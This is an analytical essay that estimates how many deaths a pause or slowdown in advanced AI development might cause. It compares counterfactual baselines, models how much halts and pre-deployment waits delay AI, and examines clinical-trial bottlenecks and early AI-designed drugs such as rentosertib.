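Brazil gave its first COVID-19 vaccination on January 17, 2021, as Gamma, a dangerous new variant, was spreading. To find out what an earlier start would have achieved, Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, first estimated what would have happened without a vaccine, using young adults as a guide. Before the campaign, COVID-19 deaths among people over 60 had risen and fallen in proportion to those among people in their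 twenties, most of whom remained unvaccinated during the period studied. When deaths among older people dropped below this proportion, the researchers attributed the difference to the vaccines.

By the end of August 2021, vaccination had prevented about 58,600 deaths among people over 60. Ferreira and colleagues then reran the model with all the vaccinations moved four or eight weeks earlier, at the same pace. The number of deaths prevented rose to about 81,600 with the four-week shift and 105,500 with the eight-week shift. The actual campaign therefore led to about 58,600 fewer deaths than no vaccination, but about 46,900 more than the same campaign eight weeks earlier.

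The vaccines existed, but it is less clear whether Brazil could have been eight weeks further along in vaccinating people. Eight weeks before January 17 was late November 2020, when even the United States had not yet authorised a vaccine. Ferreira and colleagues therefore moved every vaccination that would have fallen before January 17 to that day, which requires a large stock of doses on the first morning. They defend the scenario by noting that Brazil vaccinated 89 million people against influenza in 2010 and once immunised nearly 20 million children against polio in a single day. That is good evidence that health workers could have given the injections faster, but not that Brazil would have had the doses.

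In other models of Brazil, the number of deaths prevented depends heavily on vaccine supply. In *Preventable COVID-19 cases and deaths by alternative vaccination and non-pharmacological intervention policies*, an earlier start prevents 13% of deaths without extra doses and 41% with them. *Modelling the impact of delaying vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* assumes unlimited supply and the fastest possible vaccination from January, and estimates that Brazil would have avoided more than 127,000 of some 350,000 deaths in 2021. If one country gets its doses earlier by taking them from another, some of the deaths occur in the other country instead. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, which compares poorer countries with rich ones, avoids this problem by assuming that the additional doses are not taken from anyone else.

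People also change their behaviour while they wait for a treatment. Mulligan considered a six-month delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, when about 500,000 Americans a year were dying of the disease. A vaccine that prevents 90% of those deaths would save 225,000 people in six months. But people stay at home while they wait for a vaccine, and go out and meet others once they have it. To allow for this, Mulligan also considered cases in which deaths fall by only 33% to 67% when the vaccine arrives. The delay then causes about 83,000 to 168,000 deaths. Staying at home reduces this number but causes other harms, such as closed schools and missed medical appointments.

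### Why AI is harder

Epidemiologists have names for these different baselines. When they estimate how many deaths a risk such as smoking causes, they compare the real population with a less exposed one, and they must choose how much less exposed it is. Murray and Lopez, who developed the standard method, proposed four levels of exposure, which *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* sets out. The theoretical minimum is the level with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone can reach it today. The plausible minimum is a level that people can at least imagine reaching. The feasible minimum is a level that some real population has already reached. The cost-effective minimum is the level a country would reach by using every measure that is worth its cost.

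Botswana's 85% coverage is a feasible baseline in this sense, and drug approval on the day of application is a theoretical one. Researchers disagree about which kind to use. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* reports that some accept only baselines that real measures could achieve, while others also want unattainable ones because these show the full size of a problem. That is a fair reason to use one, but estimating how many deaths a particular decision caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

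For AI, that path must be forecast almost entirely. The medicine doesn't exist, so estimating its benefits is like guessing what Peltzman's missing drugs would have cured. Its date is also uncertain by a few years, which is about as long as many proposed delays. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström notes that Amodei expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026, or a few years later.

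If every country delays advanced AI, there will be no country like Botswana that went ahead and can be used for comparison. The best available substitute may be Peltzman's method of extending the trend from before the delay, which has the same risk of blaming a policy for a slowdown that had other causes.

Waiting to count the deaths until after a delay won't help much. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* distinguishes deaths that a past change would have prevented from deaths that a change now could still prevent. Chigwedere and colleagues counted past deaths in South Africa and could look up most of their numbers. After a worldwide delay in AI, records would show when the cures came and how many people died before then, but not when the cures would have come without the delay.

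### One pause, three counts

People arguing about AI use three baselines, often without saying which they mean. In the running example, AI-derived medicine would prevent 30 million deaths a year. Suppose that a worldwide pause leads to advanced AI arriving at the start of 2040, that treatments follow AI after the same interval in every case, and that nothing else changes.

In this invented world, AI might have arrived in 2033 on the fastest technically possible path, with governments and companies putting in all the money, chips and people they could. But nobody was planning such an effort, and most experts expected AI in 2035 without the pause. Developers later discover that a chip shortage would have delayed it until 2038 even if no government had acted.

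| Baseline | AI arrives without the pause | Length of the delay | Deaths attributed to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest technically possible path | 2033 | 7 years | 210 million |
| Path expected without the pause | 2035 | 5 years | 150 million |
| Path with the chip shortage | 2038 | 2 years | 60 million |

Nobody has changed the pause, the medicine or the number of patients, yet the largest count is three and a half times the smallest.

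The 210 million is a fair measure of what the world loses by not developing AI as fast as it can. It overstates the deaths caused by the pause, because even without the pause AI would have come two years later than on the fastest path, and 60 million of those people would have died anyway. The 150 million is correct only if nothing else would have slowed AI down. If the chip shortage was certain to happen, the pause accounts for only the 60 million deaths after 2038. Either the pause or the shortage alone would have caused the other 90 million, between 2035 and 2038, and how to divide those deaths between the two causes is a separate problem.

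People who make such a count in advance usually can't be certain whether the shortage will happen. If it has a 50% chance, the expected toll of the pause is 105 million, halfway between 60 million and 150 million. A forecast of when AI will arrive may already include the chance of shortages, accidents and other rules, in which case subtracting them again counts them twice.

The number of deaths caused by a ban that ends on a fixed date depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose that without any policy, AI is equally likely to arrive in 2035 or 2045. A rule that stops all work for five years delays AI by five years in either case and causes 150 million deaths. A rule that forbids advanced AI until 2040, but lets developers prepare for it, causes 150 million deaths if AI would have come in 2035 and none if it would have come in 2045. The second rule's expected toll is therefore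 75 million deaths, although people might call both policies a five-year delay.

### Cures that might not have come

Antiretrovirals were known to work before South Africa's government held them back, but nobody knows whether advanced AI would produce the cures its supporters expect. It could cause a catastrophe instead. Even Bostrom, who mostly favours an early launch, insists that the choice is between "different risky trajectories" and that neither developing superintelligence nor forgoing it is safe.

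The simplest way to include this is to multiply. Let p be the probability that AI leads to the cures if nobody delays it. A delay costs the full number of lives if the cures would have come, and none if they wouldn't, so the expected number is p times the full number:

expected extra deaths = p × N × (H − L)

If p is 0.8, the 150 million deaths in the running example become 120 million. This is an average, and the delay would not cause 120 million deaths in any actual history. Deaths caused by a failed AI still add nothing to the toll if the delay only postpones them.

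A p of 0.05 would reduce the expected deaths from a five-year delay in the running example from 150 million to 7.5 million. Yet Häggström points out that under some of Bostrom's assumptions, it is best to launch superintelligence immediately even with a 95% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom gets this result by counting years of life instead of deaths. A 5% chance of living another 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 that people can expect without superintelligence.

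The formula holds only if the delay doesn't change p. If the delay raises p, it also saves some of the people the cures would have saved.

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of producing the cures, which would prevent 30 million deaths a year, if it arrives at the start of 2035 and a 90% chance if it arrives five years later. If it fails, the cures never come. Over the 30 years to the end of 2064, the cures prevent an expected 720 million deaths without the delay. With the delay, they have only 25 years to work and prevent an expected 675 million. The delay therefore causes an expected 45 million deaths, whereas it would cause 120 million if the chance of success stayed at 80%. The expected totals are equal after 45 years. Over 50 years, they are 1,200 million without the delay and 1,215 million with it, so the delay saves an expected 15 million lives.

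This calculation depends on what failure means. If scientists could repair a failed AI after ten years and get the cures then, raising p would be worth much less. But if failure means that AI kills everyone, each percentage point the delay adds to p saves an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, less those who would have died of other causes in the meantime. That is more than half of the running example's 150 million.

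A delay doesn't raise p by itself. The FDA's delay over thalidomide saved thousands of Americans because German patients were taking the drug in the meantime, and the harm to them revealed the danger. More laboratory work might not have revealed it, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show it. Gieringer thought the disaster might well have happened in the United States instead if other countries had been as cautious. During a worldwide pause in AI, there would be no such early victims to learn from, so any improvement in p would have to come from safety research and other preparations.

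Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If the five-year delay in the example lowered p from 80% to 70%, the cures would prevent 525 million deaths by the end of 2064, compared with 720 million without the delay. The delay would then account for 195 million deaths, more than if the cures were certain and only came five years late.

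## How far does slowing AI developers postpone advanced AI?

A rule that slows AI developers by one month may not delay advanced AI by a month, because developers can catch up after the rule ends. Estimates of the delay per month of slowdown range from less than 0.1 months, when a single company holds back, to more than 2 months, when a short wait applies to every new model.

### Slower research with growing computing power

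In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan models the period from when AI automates the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, and so counts as advanced AI. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure taken from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the figure only as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the true length.

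The pace of AI progress in Gan's model depends on three things. The first is computing power, or compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which Gan assumes doubles every six months, whatever developers use it for. The second is the share of compute that goes into research on more capable models, which is 50% at full speed. The third is how much AI helps with that research. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning.

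speed of progress = productivity of the current AI × √(research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, a lab that quadruples its research compute only doubles its pace, and one that halves it loses only 29%. The arrival date follows in three steps:

1. Divide both sides by the productivity of the AI. The research needed to get from the first milestone to the second is then a fixed amount, whatever schedule the lab follows.
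2. Add up the research done by month T. Compute quadruples every 12 months, so the research done per month doubles every 12 months. The total by month T is proportional to √(research share) × (2^(T/12) − 1).
3. Set this total equal to the full-speed total, in which the share is 50% and T is 18.

For a research share of x percent, this gives:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 1 + √(50/x) × 1.83

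If x is 25, the right-hand side is 3.59, which is 1.84 doublings from 1. Each doubling takes 12 months, so T is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays advanced AI by only about four months. Without any growth in compute, the same cut would lengthen the time to advanced AI from 18 months to 25.5. With that growth, a rule would have to cut research from 50% of compute to 7.7% to delay advanced AI by a year.

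### Stopping research altogether

The same equation works for a complete halt. Suppose every developer stops research on more capable AI for the first 12 months of the period while compute keeps growing. Gan does not report an arrival date for this case, so what follows is a new calculation from the equation. When research resumes, compute is four times as large as at the start and research goes twice as fast. The research done between month 12 and month T is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 2, and it has to equal the same fixed amount as before:

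2^(T/12) = 2 + 1.83 = 3.83

By this calculation, research that would have taken 18 months takes about 11 after a 12-month halt, so advanced AI arrives after 23.2 months instead of 18. The halt delays it by 5.2 months, a pass-through of 0.44 months of delay per month of halt.

A longer halt has a higher pass-through, because catching up can save at most the 18 months that the research would have taken. For a 36-month halt, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an arrival in month 39.6, which the same calculation reproduces. The delay is therefore 21.6 months, or 0.6 of the halt. A five-year halt would delay advanced AI by 43 months, or 0.72 of the halt. In the running example, this would mean about 107 million deaths instead of 150 million, if nothing else changed between the AI's arrival and its benefits reaching patients.

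The delay also depends on when the halt starts. A 12-month halt that starts in month 12 of the 18 delays advanced AI by 9.3 months, and one that starts just before the end delays it by nearly the full 12, because little research is left to speed up. A halt that starts after advanced AI exists does not delay it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause of this kind. As Gan describes it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Slower development between 2029 and 2035 might delay advanced AI, but the pause itself would delay only later advances.

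All these figures depend on compute growing as usual during the halt. Over five years it would grow about a thousandfold, which is hard to believe if nobody is allowed to use it to train better models. If compute grew half as fast during the 12-month halt, the delay would be 8.4 months instead of 5.2, and if it didn't grow at all, the delay would be the full 12 months.

The design of the pause affects this growth. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project suggests, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. They would still earn money, which they could spend on chips. The project also warns that companies might generate training data for later use, and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Both would shorten the delay further.

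A halt postpones advanced AI by less than its own length only if developers are also free to speed up afterwards. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that a lab restarting a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If a regulator limited labs to an eighth, a 12-month halt would delay advanced AI by the full 12 months.

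### Companies and countries that carry on

The estimates so far assume that all developers stop together. Gan models three competing labs of equal size, each of which wants to lead the market but would lose everything in a catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 5%, its own AI arrives in month 33 instead of month 18. According to Gan, the other two respond by cutting their shares only to 44%. By the arrival formula, they finish in month 18.7, so the world gets advanced AI only about three weeks later than it otherwise would. If a rule held all three labs to 5%, the delay would be the full 15 months.

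One lab's caution could even make advanced AI arrive sooner. Its rivals' response depends on how much leading the market is worth compared with what every lab keeps whether or not it leads. When that relative value is lower than in Gan's main case, rivals speed up if one lab slows down slightly.

A country that stops alone faces a similar problem. Gan estimates that if a leading country stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

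After catching up, the follower has only its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. On these numbers, it would reach advanced AI in month 48. A five-year halt in the leading country alone would therefore delay advanced AI by 30 months, and a longer halt would delay it no further. But if the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and reach advanced AI in month 20, so even a permanent halt by the leader would cause a delay of less than two months. The delay from a national rule therefore depends far more on the rival's compute than on how long the rule lasts.

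Both countries could agree to pause, but growing compute makes the agreement harder to keep. A follower that secretly resumes research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 8.6 months if it resumes after one year, and 5.7 after two. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so the countries need more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. If a planned 36-month pause collapsed then and everyone returned to full speed, it would delay advanced AI by about 9 months instead of 22. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement could last until month 31.8. Gan chose the values that the countries place on winning and surviving for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts for a real treaty.

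### A wait before each new model

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to develop future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Unlike a pause, this limit lets researchers keep working with the previous model, but the wait recurs with each significantly better model.

A hypothetical example shows how such waits add up. Each new model doubles the speed of a company's research, so successive models take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months to develop. A rule requires the company to wait two months before using each new model for research. During each wait, the company uses the previous model and takes two months to make the progress it would have made in one month with the new model.

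| Model | Months to develop without the rule | Months with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 18 |

Each two-month wait adds only one month of delay, but there are three waits, so the fourth model arrives three months later.

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Under these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The later milestone is postponed more because more waits come before it. A 14-day wait throughout would postpone the two milestones by about two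 and four weeks, respectively.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. These delays are slightly longer than Lifland's, probably because superintelligence comes later still. They don't independently support Lifland's figures, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's latest model.

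Adding up the waits would give a longer delay than Gould and Bostock's 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticised the 14-day commitment as hopelessly short and supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be needed once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is lower because, they explain, research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

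The effect also depends on what a company may do during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting the company continue to train the model but not use it for other work. One reason is that if training had to wait too, the company would accumulate better methods without using them. The next model could then improve by a larger step, which would make up for some of the lost time.

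Postponing a single training run also does little, perhaps for a similar reason. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the postponement happens only once. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait before every model would delay AI for much longer than the six-week postponement.

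These differences affect the death toll. In the running example, AI-derived medicine would prevent about 82,000 deaths a day. Treating the six-week postponement as a six-week delay in cures would give 3.5 million deaths, whereas a delay of 2 to 3 days gives between 160,000 and 250,000. Treating the 60-day wait as a 60-day delay would instead undercount the deaths, giving 4.9 million rather than the 10.4 million that result from a delay of 126 days. All these figures depend on the one-to-one assumption.

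### Pass-throughs compared

The table puts these cases side by side. The halts start at the beginning of Gan's 18-month period.

| What slows down | Stated length | Delay to AI | Pass-through | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab of three cuts research to 5% | 15 months for that lab | 0.7 months | 0.05 | Calculated from Gan |
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run | 6 weeks | 2–3 days | 0.05–0.07 | Lifland |
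| Every developer halts | 12 months | 5.2 months | 0.44 | Calculated from Gan |
| Only the leading country halts | 5 years | 30 months | 0.5 | Calculated from Gan |
| Every developer halts | 5 years | 43 months | 0.72 | Calculated from Gan |
| Wait before each model, to full automation of AI research | 60–90 days | about 2 months | 0.7–1 | Lifland |
| Every developer halts, then keeps to its original schedule | 12 months | 12 months | 1 | Calculated from Gan |
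| Wait before each model, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | about 1.7–1.8 | Lifland |
| Wait before each model, to superintelligence | 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait before each model, to superintelligence | 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 | Gould and Bostock |

Pass-through is lowest when a single company slows down, because its rivals or its own researchers carry on. It is intermediate when a halt binds everyone, because developers catch up afterwards. The figures above 1 are that high partly because they divide the whole delay by the length of one wait, although the company waits many times. In the invented example, waits totaling six months cause a three-month delay, so the pass-through is 0.5 if all the waiting is counted and 1.5 if only a single two-month wait is counted.

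### Delays that outlast their term

Changes to the rule can also make a delay longer. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the 60 days to start only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that a company which doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't use it to build a better one. Under his rule, a company that needed six months to make a model safe for release would wait eight months instead of two. Patel also thinks releasing ever more advanced models may become very unpopular, which could delay releases further.

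Some pauses have no fixed end. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. His main goal is to prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. How long that takes depends on the science, so nobody can say in advance what N is.

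Governments might also keep renewing a pause. A commenter under *The go/no-go model is not meant to show…*, a post about Bostrom's paper, suggested that models of when to launch superintelligence could have this problem. If the best delay under a model is three years, and a year later people still have 40 years to live on average, the best delay may again be three years, and so on forever. Progress in safety research could prevent this, because a year of useful work lowers the risk, and the best remaining delay should then be about two years. But if the research stalls, or officials keep finding new dangers, each extension could look as reasonable as the first.

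Even a small chance that a delay lasts much longer than planned matters for the expected number of deaths. If a five-year delay has a 10% chance of becoming a 50-year one, its expected length is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 years, nearly twice the planned length. There is little evidence for any particular probability, so advocates on either side can greatly change the estimated death toll by the probability they choose.

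### How far to trust the models

Gan's results are sensitive to the assumption that the period would last 18 months at full speed. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, but one forecast gives a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years, and another gives a 10% chance that it takes longer than 15.5 years. The 12-month halt at the start would delay advanced AI by 8.1 months if the period lasted 9 months at full speed, but by only 2 months if it lasted 36, because most of the research would then happen near the end, when far more compute is available. The model also doesn't cover a pause that starts earlier, when human researchers do more of the work, because the period begins with AI that already automates machine-learning engineering.

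Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The expected death toll depends on the average delay, which may be much longer than the median if there is some chance of a very long delay.

None of these models includes medicine. Their end points are AI that surpasses human scientists, does nearly all white-collar work or is superintelligent. AI might become good enough to design important drugs well before it reaches any of these points, in which case a pause that starts late would postpone few of those drugs. A pause that starts early might postpone nearly all of them, except those that researchers can find with the AI they already have. Two pauses that delay advanced AI by the same number of months could therefore delay medical discoveries by quite different amounts.

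## Once advanced AI exists, what decides when a cure reaches patients?

Before a new drug can save anyone, people have to invent it, test it on volunteers, get regulatory approval, make enough of it and get it to clinics. Advanced AI may invent the drug very quickly. If none of the other work can start until the AI has finished, a five-year delay in AI delays the drug by five years. But if some of that work can start earlier and would have finished after the AI anyway, the drug may be less than five years late, or even on time.

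### Critical path and slack

Engineers who plan large projects look for the critical path, the chain of necessary steps that determines when the project finishes. Delaying any step on it delays the whole project. Other steps have slack, which is how long they can be delayed before the project finishes late.

In the running example, with its 30 million preventable deaths a year, suppose that without a delay, advanced AI arrives in year 4 and designs the cure immediately. Hospitals are expanding their trial capacity for reasons unrelated to AI, but they will have no room for this trial until year 8. The trial then takes three years, and the cure reaches patients in year 11.

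A five-year delay moves the AI to year 9. The hospitals have had room for a year by then, so the trial starts immediately and the cure arrives in year 12. It comes one year late, and the delay costs 30 million lives instead of 150 million. The AI had four years of slack, so a delay of four years or less would have cost no lives at all. For a delay of N years:

delay to the cure = N − slack (or zero, if the slack is longer than N)

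Suppose instead that the hospitals start a four-year expansion only when the AI has a drug for them to test. Without a delay, the AI arrives in year 4, the hospitals have room for the trial in year 8 and the cure comes in year 11, as before. With the five-year delay, the AI arrives in year 9, the hospitals have room in year 13 and the cure comes in year 16. The delay causes the full 150 million deaths, because the hospitals don't start expanding until the AI arrives.

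Slow trials or hospitals reduce the deaths caused by a delay in AI only if people get on with the slow step during the delay. The earlier case with ten years of trials showed that slowness alone doesn't reduce them.

Even when trial places are scarce, a delay in AI can postpone every cure by the full length of the delay. Suppose advanced AI designs 1,000 drugs as soon as it arrives, each able to prevent 30,000 deaths a year, and hospitals can start 100 trials a year. Without a delay, the trials start between years 4 and 14. With a five-year delay, they start between years 9 and 19, and every drug is five years late, because hospitals can't save unused trial places for later. The delay causes fewer deaths only if the number of places grows in the meantime. If it doubled in year 9 with or without the AI, the first drug would still be five years late, but the last would be only two and a half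 years late. The average delay would be about 3.1 years, which would mean about 94 million deaths.

Nobody knows how much slack advanced AI will have, and using a single best guess tends to underestimate the death toll. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have no slack or eight years of it. A five-year delay in AI then has a 50% chance of making the cure five years late and a 50% chance of not delaying it at all, so the expected toll is 75 million. Using the average slack of four years, as in the first example, would give a toll of only 30 million.

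### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

The best-known forecast of what AI will do for medicine is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that "powerful AI" would allow biologists to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI, there and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would do everything human biologists do, not just analyse their data.

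Amodei noted that experiments on animals and people take time, and he was very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year. He suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it helps when other things hold research back. The economist Benjamin Jones built a model around this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), in which AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

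A delay in advanced AI can delay a cure by just as long, even when extra intelligence would save little time. Suppose a cure needs 30 years of human thought and then seven years of tests. AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would finish in 10 years (3 + 7), and AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would finish in just over 7. Making the AI a hundred times faster therefore saves less than three years. But if either AI arrives five years late, and nobody makes progress in the meantime, the cure comes five years late. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years also starts when powerful AI arrives, so delaying the AI by five years moves the whole period back by five years.

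Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, thinks Amodei has misdiagnosed the problem. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) writes that she has seen how people develop a new therapy and that intelligence "was definitely not the bottleneck". By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of drugs the FDA approves each year has stayed flat for decades. When her father developed the oesophageal cancer that killed him, about 20% of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later 21.9% did. She blames this slow progress on gaps in the data, the complexity of biology, regulation and badly aligned incentives. She adds that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use, which contradicts Piper's view that it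 needed far more researchers.

Her figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 73-day doubling time for knowledge must mostly measure how much people publish, and the number of papers can grow quickly even when good ideas are scarce. Oesophageal cancer is also an unusually bleak example. The American death rate from all cancers has fallen by about a third since 1991, although the decline in smoking accounts for much of that.

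A recent schizophrenia drug suggests that treatments are sometimes delayed for lack of an idea. The science writer Dattani and the grantmaker Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, tell its story. In the 1990s, researchers testing xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but they shelved it because it also caused vomiting and stomach pain. Other scientists later found that the drug acted on the same kind of receptor in the gut as in the brain. The solution was to add a second drug, trospium, which blocks the effect outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination in 2024, about three decades after researchers noticed the effect on hallucinations. An AI that had suggested the pairing in 2000 might have saved many of those years, though someone would still have had to pay for the trials.

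Trefethen is hopeful about AI for discoveries like this one, because manufacturers already know how to make many such drugs cheaply. Dattani is more cautious, because scientists still have to confirm a promising match between a drug and a disease in cells, animals and people, and few matches pass those tests. For rare diseases, there may also be too little data for AI to find a pattern.

### Which bottlenecks create slack?

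Trefethen describes two groups who seldom talk to each other. Many of his friends in San Francisco share Piper's vision of a vast AI workforce that delivers the cures within a few years. People who have worked in drug development tend to think biology is too complicated for this. They point to Eroom's law, the tendency for new drugs to become harder and more expensive to develop over time. They see the main obstacles as side effects, the expense of trials, the difficulty of manufacturing new kinds of treatment, and health systems that fail to get drugs to the people who need them.

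Someone could accept all four obstacles and still think that a delay in AI would cause a great many deaths. Researchers can test a drug for side effects and run trials of it only after AI has discovered it. But a government can train trial staff and build clinics before it knows which drugs they will be for. It can also have some factories built early, because a plant that makes pills can make many different kinds, but a new kind of cell therapy may need equipment that nobody can design in advance.

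Javorsky's obstacles differ in the same way. She points out that no one can complete a clinical study faster than the disease progresses in human bodies, which mostly means that patients will wait a long time after the AI arrives, whenever it arrives. But if bad incentives mean that no company would pay to test an unprofitable drug, the drug reaches nobody with or without a delay in AI, so the people it might have cured don't belong among the 30 million preventable deaths.

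Her point about missing data does suggest that AI could arrive later without delaying a cure. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures built up over decades. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that no such collection exists for cancer, and that scientists can't simply assemble one from samples in their freezers. The data has to grow "at the pace of natural aging". Suppose scientists start a ten-year study of ageing volunteers today, and the AI can't find the cure without it. AI that arrives in year 4 has to wait six years for the data, so a five-year delay, to year 9, doesn't delay the cure. But if scientists don't know what to measure until advanced AI tells them, the ten years start when the AI arrives, and a five-year delay in AI delays the cure by five years.

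MRI scanners, in the earlier example, had to wait for other industries. *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a similar argument about medicine as a whole. The three, who founded a company called Mechanize that aims to automate work, think the world economy is too small for radically new medicine. If ordinary growth will eventually supply the missing infrastructure without AI, then AI could arrive somewhat later without delaying cures. But people who expect AI to automate most jobs also expect it to make the economy grow much faster, so in their view a delay in AI would delay the infrastructure too.

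Faster research makes it more likely that something else will be the bottleneck. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress in a decade. In a summary for Forethought, their research institute, they estimate the growth in AI's cognitive work at more than twentyfold a year. They call the result asymmetric acceleration, because human institutions won't speed up nearly as much as research does. A regulator that reviews drugs at today's pace would then be far behind. A delay in AI would cause fewer deaths if the regulator spent the extra time hiring and writing new rules before it had AI-developed drugs to review, but just as many if it waited for the applications to pile up.

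### What AI-designed drugs show so far

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Several have progressed far enough in development for us to see which steps AI has shortened. The tracker also gives the FDA's figures for the usual phases of testing.

| Phase | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
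| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: first signs of benefit | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | about 25–30% |

The three phases of clinical trials take about two to seven years in total, not counting the gaps between them or the FDA's review. Multiplying the phases' success rates gives the share of drugs entering trials that get through all three, which is about 6% or 7%.

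#### Rentosertib

The clearest example of a drug from AI is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company says its projects take 13 months on average from start to choice of candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. By its own account, then, AI saves 17 to 35 months.

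Testing has gone more slowly. The company first tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, then gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug saves lives. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver damage among the side effects.

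The first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, more than a year after the journal published those results. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres. Each patient takes it for one year, but the main results aren't expected until October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. That leaves about two of the three years for finding patients and other work around the treatment. If recruitment took two years, each centre would enrol an average of between three and four patients a year.

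An antibody for severe asthma, GB-0895, is on a similar schedule. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly to its target and last longer in the body. Two phase 3 trials, each with 786 planned participants, began around January 2026. The company doesn't expect to finish enrolling people until the first half of 2028, and the main results should follow around the end of that year.

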